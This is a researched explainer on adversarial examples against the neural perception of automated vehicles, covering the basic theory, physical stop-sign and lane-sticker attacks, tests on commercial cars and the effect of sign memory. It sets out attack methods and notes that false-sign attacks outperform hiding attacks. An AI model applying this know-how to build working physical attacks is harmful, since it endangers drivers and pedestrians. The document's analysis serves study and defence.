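# Adversarial Vulnerability, the Deployment of Neural Perception in Safety-Critical Systems, and the Alternatives

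## What does it mean to fool a perception system, and what would count as a setback?

Neural perception uses trained neural networks to turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as which objects are present, how far away they are and what a road sign means. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, with constants, called weights, set by training on examples. Older software relied instead on rules that programmers wrote. Carmakers use neural networks to find pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, and developers of aircraft systems and medical devices use them for similar work.

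In December 2013, researchers at Google, New York University and other institutions reported that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. By 2014, people were publicly debating whether the discovery would hold back self-driving cars. The answer depends partly on the network and partly on the rest of the system between the network and the brakes.

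### From camera to brakes

A vehicle's camera typically records about 30 images, or frames, a second. The computer receives each frame as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A detection network processes the grid and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, as described in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

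The next step, tracking, joins the boxes from successive frames into trajectories. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. A Kalman filter, a statistical procedure for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame. A matching algorithm pairs these predictions with the new boxes, mostly by how much they overlap, and the filter then corrects its estimate of each object's position and speed. At 30 frames a second, with settings the paper takes from earlier work, the tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in 6 frames (a fifth of a second), and drops an existing track only after 60 frames (two seconds) without a match. A single false or missed box therefore rarely matters. To erase a tracked car just by hiding it from the detector, an attacker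 would have to keep it hidden for two seconds without a break, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres.

A prediction module uses the tracks to forecast where other road users will go. A planning module then chooses a path and a speed, and a control module converts these into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so, as Khan and colleagues put it, an error in perception can cascade into a wrong plan and a dangerous manoeuvre.

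In designs with separate modules, detection is usually learned, control usually is not, and the steps in between vary. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) examines version 9.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. It lists neural networks for finding obstacles in camera images and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), for handling traffic lights and lanes, and for predicting the paths of others, with a Kalman filter available to combine camera and lidar. Apollo's control module uses two textbook methods that predate deep learning, according to *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a similar division. *X-CAR* (2022) describes it as using learned detection, a Kalman filter for tracking, a planner that mixes rules with some learning, and classical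 control.

Conventional algorithms that process a detector's output do not necessarily correct its errors. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered simulated driving video to attack only the detector, not the Kalman filter or the matching algorithm. On a standard tracking score that runs from 0 to 100%, systems built on the YOLOv3 detector fell from between 53 and 56% to between 15 and 17%. Systems built on the newer YOLOv4 fell to between 25 and 27%. The attack changed the pixels directly, and the experiment measured tracking quality, not whether a car would have crashed. When Wu and colleagues applied the same alteration to every frame, many of the false detections were labelled "bird" or "chair", which a system that tracks vehicles would often discard.

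Driving systems also now use learned networks for more steps that were once conventional. In 2022 *SoK*, an earlier survey of the field by Shen, Wang and colleagues, reported that end-to-end designs, in which one network goes from sensor data to driving commands, were used only for demonstrations. Two years later Wang and colleagues called them the preferred design for most current systems. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design between the conventional and end-to-end approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a learned decoder that predicts what others will do and generates the vehicle's trajectory. A separate onboard layer then validates that trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*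 finds the vision-language part similar to how Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems. As networks take over tracking and planning, fewer conventional filters remain that might stop a detector's mistake from affecting how the vehicle drives.

### The adversarial example

Write x for an image, treated as a list of numbers, and f for the function that a trained network computes, so that f(x) is the label it assigns. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d for which

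f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with the size of d at most e.

Researchers measure the size of d either as the largest change to any single number in the image or as the overall length of the vector d. The definition assumes that the network labels x correctly and that e is small enough that a person would give both images the same label. For a detector, f(x) is a set of boxes, so a difference can mean that a box has disappeared, moved or been added.

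In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with an optimisation routine that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the wrong label more likely. The method succeeded on every network and every image they tried. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

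Random noise is far less effective than tailored changes of the same size. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with an average distortion of 0.058 raised one small network's error rate to 100%, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, written for a university reading group in 2014, concluded that the structure of the change matters as well as its size.

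Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered digits on other networks. Images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a version with layers of 100 units 20% of the time, a simple linear classifier 38% of the time, and a network of a quite different type only 2.7% of the time. To see whether shared training data explained this, they trained the same design separately on each half of the training images. Images made to fool one network raised the other's error rate to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

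Researchers call this effect transfer. In these experiments it was partial, and it grew quickly with the size of the change. All the figures come from small networks that read handwritten digits, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would transfer between two road-scene detectors.

### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets that are extremely rare yet close to almost every image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a model with no hidden layers.

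A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative weight, each by e. Each change increases the score, so with n input values and weights of average size m, the score rises by e × m × n.

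A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value changes by one brightness step, 1/255, in whichever direction lowers the score for "pedestrian". The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, this can reduce the probability of "pedestrian" from 95% to 5%.

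The same arithmetic shows why random noise has so little effect. If each value goes up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift is only about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's 5.9. Halving the image's width and height, with the same weights, reduces the attacker's shift to about 1.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are nearly so because their designers make them that way to ease training. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, in which the attacker computes the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a single step that way. The method made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but the digits stayed legible. Much smaller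 changes to a photograph of a panda moved a network from "panda" with 60% confidence to "gibbon" with 99%, according to figures Goodfellow later gave in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*.

The linear account also offers a reason for transfer. Two networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change in the input that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave examples made against a deep network to a simple linear-type classifier, the two agreed on the wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. Averaging twelve networks did not help much, since images made against just one of them still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the twelve combined. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain every mistake or every case of transfer.

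The argument is not specific to neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled linear classifiers, and Goodfellow reported adversarial examples for every type of model his group had tested, including nearest neighbour, a method that looks up the most similar training example.

### Attackers and accidents

Whether any of this endangers a vehicle depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, classifies attacks along these lines. Shen and colleagues list attackers' goals on the road, which differ in how much harm they involve, as collisions, traffic violations such as running a stop sign, and mere obstruction, such as using a false red light to leave a car stuck in its lane.

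In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values, as in all the experiments described so far. On a moving car this would require access to the data somewhere between the camera and the network, and someone with that access might find easier ways to do damage. A physical attack puts something in front of the sensor, such as a sticker, a printed sign or a beam of light. It has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change, but it can be visible as long as it looks harmless to passers-by. A sticker changes a small part of the image a great deal, so a bound on the change to each pixel does not describe it well.

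In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker without the weights can mount a black-box attack, either by sending the system trial inputs and observing the outputs, or by transfer, which means training a substitute network, building adversarial examples against it and trying them on the target. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on how well attacks transfer from the substitute to the target.

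Even a successful attack on the network may leave the vehicle unharmed. Shen and colleagues point out that a missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and that tracking may compensate for the missed detection. A high rate of model-level success, the share of single inputs on which the network errs, therefore does not establish a high rate of system-level success, the share of trials in which the whole vehicle behaves wrongly. This is true even when the test uses a moving car. Jia and colleagues cite road tests at 6 and 30 km/h in which an attack succeeded about 70% of the time, but only against the object detector, and they argue that such an attack could still leave the tracker's output unchanged.

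Natural errors are also a separate category. Darkness, rain or an odd viewing angle can cause a network to miss a pedestrian without anyone intending it, and ordinary test driving will reveal many such failures. Adversarial examples are, in Goodfellow's words, "very unlikely to occur naturally", so a vehicle could drive millions of miles without encountering one. Its safety record would then be good evidence about ordinary driving but almost no evidence about how it would perform if someone looked for a weakness.

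### Four possible outcomes

A setback for neural perception could take several forms, and each leaves different traces.

| Outcome | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | Regulators or manufacturers stop using neural perception where errors can kill | Bans, refusals of approval or product withdrawals that cite attacks |
| Delayed | The same kind of product arrives, but later than it otherwise would have | Postponements that a company or regulator attributes to attacks, or a slowdown after 2013 that other causes cannot explain |
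| Redirected | Deployment continues with a different design, such as extra sensors, a checker that can override the network, or perception without neural networks | A change of design, together with evidence that concern about attacks prompted it |
| Unchanged | Developers and regulators proceed much as they would have without the discovery | Growing reliance on learned components, and approvals and design decisions in which attacks play no part |

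A missed launch date alone does not count as a delay caused by adversarial vulnerability, since funding problems, ordinary crashes and technical difficulty also hold products back. Outcomes may differ between industries, and one company may redirect its designs while another keeps its existing ones.

Redirection is the easiest to claim by mistake, because many designs that would help against attacks have other justifications. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), for example, defends using cameras, lidar and radar together, with an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. An engineer worried about adversarial examples might well ask for the same things, but the reasons Waymo gives are redundancy, poor visibility and the difficulty of understanding how a single end-to-end network reaches its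 decisions, not attacks. The same post recommends replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger learned models, and the checking layer itself uses AI. A Waymo executive told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors rely increasingly on single end-to-end systems, though he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Companies may have security reasons that they do not publish, so a blog post that omits them is weak evidence that there were none. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would be stronger evidence because it should list the hazards that the developer considered.

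## Why did some expect the discovery to hold deployment back, and why did others disagree?

In May 2014, five months after Szegedy and colleagues reported their finding, mikejuk posted *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* on the technology news site Slashdot, asking what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian standing in front of the car for clear road. The post drew 230 comments, which include rough versions of most of the replies people still give.

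Several readers pointed out that people misperceive things too. Someone who mistakes a paper bag for a dog corrects the error a moment later, because the bag or their eyes move, and a car's camera would likewise supply a new frame within milliseconds. Another reader objected that optical illusions persist no matter how much the eyes move. Some preferred to have several networks vote on the answer. Others replied that several networks could be wrong at once, and that the networks and the voting system together may amount to one larger network.

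Some also called for a comparison with human drivers, since a society that accepted no deaths from cars would not allow them. One reader replied that human error is at least familiar. A person may misjudge a shape on a stormy night, but will not recognise one child and then mistake a similar-looking child for a washing machine. A machine that might make that mistake would need exhaustive testing before anyone could call its errors insignificant.

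One of the replies no longer applies. A reader who had taken a course from Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's car project, recalled no mention of neural networks. As far as they could tell, the car avoided whatever its lidar detected, or braked. Google's project later became Waymo, whose cars now rely on neural networks.

Over the next few years the case for expecting a setback took four main forms, which concern proof, scale, brittleness and public trust.

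### No bound on the errors, no safety case

A safety case has to put an upper limit on how often a dangerous failure will happen. For a neural network, the usual evidence is its error rate on test images that were not in its training set. That rate predicts future errors only if future images come from the same source as the test images, and an attacker chooses images that do not. If misclassified images lie close to nearly every correctly classified one, a low test error sets no limit on the error rate under attack, so a developer cannot complete a safety case that depends on the network being right. One of the Slashdot readers argued that the standard mathematical justification for learning from data assumes that training and test data follow the same distribution, and that an adversary breaks this assumption.

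Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite an extreme case in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error on an artificial dataset was below one in 100 million. A camera running at 30 frames a second would take more than five weeks of continuous driving to record 100 million frames, and would be expected to capture at most one such error in that time. Gilmer and colleagues add that nobody had shown the same tight link between test error and vulnerability for real image datasets.

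A more practical obstacle is that robustness is hard to measure. A tester whose attack fails learns only that this particular attack doesn't work. Finding the true worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers found weaker than first reported.

The best reply is that a safety case covers the whole vehicle, not just the network. No detector catches every sign, and some junctions that should have a stop sign have none, so designers must already build a car that stays safe when it detects no sign. A car that stays safe after a missed sign does so whatever caused the miss, including an adversarial attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly distinguishes flaws in individual models from the security of the systems that contain them.

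This helps only if the other parts also catch errors that an attacker has designed to get past them. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which tested attacks in a self-driving context, found that object tracking makes attacks harder but still leaves the car vulnerable to carefully made examples that reliably deceive the detector. The developer still needs a bound, but for the whole system rather than the network alone. This may be manageable for stop signs, because a map can independently record where they are, but a map can't record where a pedestrian will be.

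### One pattern, every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but cars with the same software version have the same weights, so an image that fools one car should fool the rest under the same conditions. An attacker could experiment on a single car in private and then publish a pattern for others to print. One discovery would then endanger the whole fleet, and the danger would grow with every car sold.

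The attacker might not have to design the pattern. A reader of the blog post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier on Security, 2017) argued that with millions of cars reading signs every day, some splash of paint or stuck leaf would sooner or later cause havoc, and people would then copy and refine it. Ian Goodfellow made a related point in a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues where he disagrees with his co-authors. He wrote that, for security, the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

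All of this assumes that a printed pattern keeps working while a car drives towards it. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that it would not. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by repeatedly applying the fast gradient sign method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect.

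Extra distance did not always weaken the attack. Some prints carried coarser patterns, which the team had made with the one-step method to fool a separate sign classifier. Their detection rate was 47% at half a metre, compared with 67% for clean signs, and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30%. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which an approaching car soon passes.

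They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a simple rolling majority vote over recent frames would therefore make the car stop.

The title claimed more than the experiments supported. YOLO detected the stop sign in only 30% of the team's unaltered photographs. The team also said their attack was not ideal, because much of it targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to recognising a stop sign. They concluded only that "we might not need to worry", and left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

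OpenAI answered within days. On 17 July Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile: enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of just 1.002 restored the correct label. He then changed what the attacker optimises. Let T stand for a random change of view, such as a rescaling, rotation or shift. An attacker who wants a pattern that survives such changes can choose the alteration d that maximises

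the average, over many random T, of log P(wrong label | T(x + d)).

The usual attack is the special case in which T leaves the image unchanged. With the new target, Athalye produced one cat picture that the network misclassified at every scale he wanted, and another that it still misclassified when the picture was also rotated, shifted and made noisy. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) presented the method. For the moving-camera argument, this means that an attacker who knows the car will see many views can include many views in the optimisation.

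According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars researchers are trying to hack the world*, the OpenAI work took five days. Goodfellow told the reporter that even the Illinois results showed that the altered signs interfered with the detector. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois authors, said the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed".

However, OpenAI had fooled a classifier, which only labels an image, whereas a car relies on a detector. The Illinois team made this distinction in October. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard detectors on images and videos of real stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues had covered with stickers or posters so that a sign classifier misread them. The detectors found the sign in every still image, and in the videos they did about as well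 as on ordinary stop signs.

Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained the difference. Evtimov's group had cut each sign out of the picture and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around the sign imprecisely, so the pattern falls in a different place within the box each time. Lu's group claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, and stressed that they were not claiming detectors were immune.

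Two months later, three of the same four researchers built one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised a pattern over frames from 12 videos in which a camera approached a stop sign. When added digitally to new videos, the pattern fooled the detector Faster R-CNN and, unmodified, a second detector, YOLO. But fooling them as the camera moved took drastic, conspicuous changes to the sign. The researchers also printed three versions, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third and most extreme version did better, though the researchers noted that poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may have contributed.

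An attacker willing to deface a sign conspicuously could also remove it. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and against any software. Covering it with a bag would also work. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. Readers of the Schneier post had made much the same point about swapping signs by hand or dropping things from bridges. One recalled that in 1996 three friends stole road signs after a night of drinking. A truck later hit a car at a junction where the stop sign was missing, and the three teenagers in the car died.

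For road signs, this is a strong reply to the argument from scale. A pattern that works on a whole fleet saves later attackers the trouble of designing one, but someone still has to put it up at each junction, which takes about as much effort as pulling the sign down. An altered sign may be harder to notice than a missing one, however. A missing sign endangers every driver, and anyone who knows the junction may report it, whereas human drivers would still read an altered sign correctly, so it could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may offer deniability or go undetected for longer. The reply is also weaker for attacks that don't involve signs, because an attacker has no equally simple substitute for a pattern that hides a person or vehicle from the network.

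### Brittleness in ordinary conditions

The argument from brittleness applies even without an attacker. People recognise a stop sign despite dirt, stickers or an odd angle, but attacks show that a network's output can change because of differences that people ignore. Weather, wear and vandalism constantly produce such differences, so ordinary driving should eventually expose the same weakness, in places that nobody can predict.

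*ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, supports this with photographs of real stop signs that the detector misread, although nobody had designed them to fool it. Some are in a foreign language, some have graffiti or stickers, and some are partly hidden. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the photographs do not show how often such errors occur. Quartz mentions a Carnegie Mellon professor whose Tesla mistook a highway junction sign for a 105 mph speed limit.

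Gilmer and colleagues ran a small experiment on the digit-reading network then best defended against small changes to each pixel. They drew a single straight line across the image at a random angle, which left the digit legible. They typically needed only six tries to produce an error. When they instead changed only the background around the digit, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Training against one kind of change had not given the network anything like a human understanding of what a digit is.

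But developers can measure a weakness through ordinary testing if it appears under ordinary conditions. They can drive the car, log the misreadings, retrain the network and compare the resulting crash rate with that of human drivers. Chance errors are also easier to filter out than attacks. Lu and colleagues observed in their July paper that a detector's natural mistakes vary randomly from frame to frame, while the effects of an attack are consistent. The majority vote across frames that they proposed as a defense against attacks is therefore better suited to chance errors. It does not help when the cause of an error is present in every frame, as with a stop sign written in French.

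It is also doubtful that a network's weakness to attacks predicts accidents. Adversarial examples rarely arise by chance, so this weakness is little direct evidence of how the network will handle fog or graffiti. Gilmer and colleagues' paper gives evidence for the reverse inference, that if a model makes any errors on ordinary data, a sufficiently powerful attacker can often find adversarial examples too. A developer who wants to know how a car copes with graffiti will learn more from photographs of graffiti than from optimised patterns.

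### Trust, liability and total harm

In 2017 the science writer Simson Garfinkel predicted in MIT Technology Review that a few accidents would stop the deployment of driverless vehicles, though probably not of advanced driver assistance. Such predictions rest on both psychological and legal arguments. People forgive a machine less readily than a person, as a Slashdot reader had remarked about automated telephone menus, and a film of a car ignoring a stop sign is easier to understand than a low average crash rate. Injured people can also sue the manufacturer. One public demonstration could therefore end deployment even if the cars were safer than human drivers overall. After the OpenAI result, the news site Inverse suggested that self-driving cars might need more than ten years of testing before they became widespread.

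Lawyers have been less alarmed about liability than this suggests. *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura et al., 2019), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that existing US civil liability law is flexible enough to deal with most claims over hacked vehicles. Manufacturers may have to pay for harm caused by criminals who hack their cars, but they can insure against these costs and build them into their prices. The study also advises manufacturers to track attacks and guard against similar ones, so a published attack may make it harder for a company to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

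The reply to the fear of a public backlash is that the right test is total harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared introducing automated cars when they are just better than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They found that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Extended to attacks, the reasoning becomes an inequality. Deployment reduces harm if

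S > a × h,

where S is the harm saved each year in ordinary driving, a is the number of successful attacks a year, and h is the average harm per attack.

The RAND article quotes a 2016 speech that put US road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. Suppose, for illustration, that automated cars did a tenth of the driving and caused 10% fewer deaths than people would have over the same distance. They would save 352 lives a year. If each successful attack killed two people, attackers would have to succeed 176 times a year to cancel the benefit. With no attacks on record, a is zero, and any safety gain satisfies the inequality.

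The trouble is that a depends on the deployment itself. Fog is no more frequent when there are more automated cars on the road, but attacks may well be, because attackers respond to opportunity. Suppose there are n cars. The harm saved then grows in proportion to n, say as s × n. If the number of altered signs grows with n, because more people have a reason to make them, and the number of automated cars passing each sign also grows with n, the harm from attacks grows as k × n². The condition becomes

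s × n > k × n², or n < s / k.

Under these assumptions, a fleet can have an excellent record while it is small and still do net harm once it passes a certain size. Attacks might grow more slowly than the square of n, and manufacturers update their software after the first incident. But a low attack count from years when automated cars were rare is weak evidence of how many attacks to expect once they are common.

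Garfinkel's article makes the same point with historical examples. In 2017 there were no reports of hostile hackers targeting self-driving vehicles, which he considered a problem in itself. The first online shops had no malicious attackers either, and early email enthusiasts did not foresee spam, but in both cases attackers arrived after the users did. Garfinkel suggested that drivers who had lost their jobs to automation, or bored teenagers with a laser pointer, might attack cars.

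The frequency of attacks also affects which network a developer should choose, since training a network to resist attack often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one such network made fewer errors overall than an undefended network only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow thought it was usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one is always present. A developer must therefore estimate how often attackers will be present, and past experience offers little guidance.

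Total harm also matters mainly for deciding what a regulator ought to permit. It does not show how the public will react to a particular death, so Garfinkel's prediction about that reaction could be right even if every figure in the inequality favoured deployment.

### A missing guarantee

In *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a forum post from March 2019, the researcher Catherine Olsson distinguished between adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem and as a real-world threat. She wrote that machine learning experts usually know the difference, but journalists and policy specialists often miss it.

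Applied to cars, the distinction leads to a middle position. An altered stop sign that fools a network is a counterexample which proves that the developer has no guarantee the network will read every stop sign as a person would, even if no one ever puts such a sign on a road. Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking signs over is a good objection to the claim that saboteurs will use subtle patterns, but the developer still lacks that guarantee.

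Research papers have often blurred the two questions. A commenter on Olsson's post complained that many papers study imperceptible changes without saying why, and wondered whether researchers invoke real-world danger because they think reviewers expect it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still goes from the existence of imperceptible changes to a "huge risk" for automated driving within a few lines. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors originally intended small pixel changes as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over.

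On this middle view, the discovery's effect on deployment depends on what evidence the people who approve a vehicle require. The discovery need not delay deployment if they accept a good driving record as sufficient. But if they require proof that a component behaves correctly on every input it could receive, a single altered sign that the component misreads shows that the developer cannot yet provide that proof.

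## How well do attacks work on whole vehicles?

In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, filmed it from a moving vehicle, and ran the video through a sign classifier. The classifier identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in about 85% of the frames, but it was not connected to steering or brakes, so the experiment did not test a whole vehicle.

In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on the road at a junction and caused a Tesla Model S to steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which mistook the stickers for a lane line. Making the car miss real lane markings was harder because it required conspicuous alterations. Tesla replied that the scenario was unrealistic because a driver can take over at any moment by steering or braking.

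A demonstration on one car is weak evidence about other cars. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues) reviewed 121 papers and traced how far the errors in each could travel through a vehicle's software. It identified several reasons why a successful attack on one component may not lead to harm at the vehicle level. A false object usually has to seem close to the car before the car brakes hard, and an error has to recur in nearly every frame before it misleads the module that predicts where other road users will go. Tracking sometimes helps the attacker by filling gaps in an intermittent false detection. Several studies of attacks on prediction showed success in isolated frames without showing that the effect would last.

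### Four cars on sale

Before 2024, researchers who tried altered signs on commercial cars had each tested a single car model, sometimes without naming it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four. They estimate that these represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They published a list of five models, including one they had not tested, to keep readers from knowing exactly which cars the results describe.

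They used three published attack methods, including the one behind the 2017 stop sign, on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' own networks, so they designed the patterns against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. All the patterns they tried on the cars were meant to hide a sign, not to create a false one. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph, outdoors, on sunny afternoons, and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar from run to run.

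Of 30 attack set-ups, 28 failed. The other two worked in all three runs, but both involved stop signs and the same car. No pattern worked on the other three cars or hid a speed limit sign. The same kinds of attack had done much better against academic models in earlier papers.

The successful attacks show that commercial systems are not immune. Someone with no inside knowledge of a car on sale used methods from published papers to make it miss a stop sign repeatedly. But the pattern did not work on other manufacturers' cars, so there is little support here for the fear that one pattern could affect every automated vehicle. One pattern could still affect a whole fleet of identical robotaxis.

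Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about one time in 20. Likewise, an attack that failed in these tests might still work now and then. We also can't tell from this experiment how the cars would fare against someone who had extracted the manufacturer's network and designed a pattern for it directly. Most of the attempts probably failed at transfer, which that attacker would not depend on.

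The safety effect of a missed sign depends on the car. In many cars on sale, sign recognition only shows signs on the dashboard or warns the driver, who is still supposed to see them, so hiding a sign from the system removes a reminder.

### The effect of sign memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they no longer need it, for example because they have passed the sign's position. This changes how to read the earlier research. The tracker described earlier drops an object after two seconds without a match, so an attacker can make it lose the object. Sign memory depends on position rather than time, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding a sign after one of these three cars has detected it.

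To hide a sign from a system with memory, the attacker must therefore succeed in every frame in which the sign is legible. To create a false sign, the attacker needs only one success. Suppose a camera records N such frames, each an independent trial. If p is the chance of hiding the sign in one frame and q the chance of making a false sign appear in one frame, then

chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach = p^N

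chance of a false sign registering = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Over 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second at 30 frames a second, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, of hiding it in all of them. An attack with only a 10% chance of producing a false sign in each frame has a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of producing at least one.

| Frames in which the sign is legible | Hiding, at 90% per frame | False sign, at 10% per frame |
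|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The attacker would need a per-frame success rate of about 96.6% to hide the sign in half of all 20-frame approaches. A per-frame rate of only 3.4% would make a false sign register equally often.

Real frames are correlated. Consecutive frames show the same pattern in the same light from almost the same angle, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works in every frame of an approach or in none, so hiding works 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, as in a single frame. Actual success rates lie between these and the rates for independent frames. With memory, hiding is at least as hard as in the hardest single frame, and producing a false sign is at least as easy as in the easiest one, whatever the correlation.

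Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account when they recalculated success rates for attacks on academic sign-reading models. Hiding attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time and appearing attacks 87.6% in one comparison, and 12.4% and 64.2% in another. Appearing attacks therefore did better by 42.5 and 51.8 percentage points, compared with 76 points in the worked example. The researchers say the gap can in principle reach 93.8 points or more. The formulas above give 93.8 if both attacks work in half of all frames and the sign is legible in only five frames. The researchers also found that the usual measure of success, which counts single frames, can differ from the result for the whole sign-reading system by about 50 points.

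So an attack with a reported 10% success rate at creating false signs may be more serious than one with a reported 90% success rate at hiding real ones. A false stop sign could make a car brake unexpectedly, and a false speed limit could make it go too fast. But the study tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so it doesn't show how often a false sign would fool them.

Sign memory helps a car avoid missing real signs, but it also makes the car more likely to accept false ones. Lu and colleagues had proposed a majority vote over recent frames as a defence, which has the opposite effect if frames are independent. If an attack hides a sign 90% of the time per frame, the chance that the detector finds the sign in more than half of 20 frames is less than one in a million, so the attack would almost always win the vote. A false sign that appears in 10% of frames would almost never win. A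 designer who wants to miss as few real signs as possible will therefore prefer memory, despite the greater risk from false signs.

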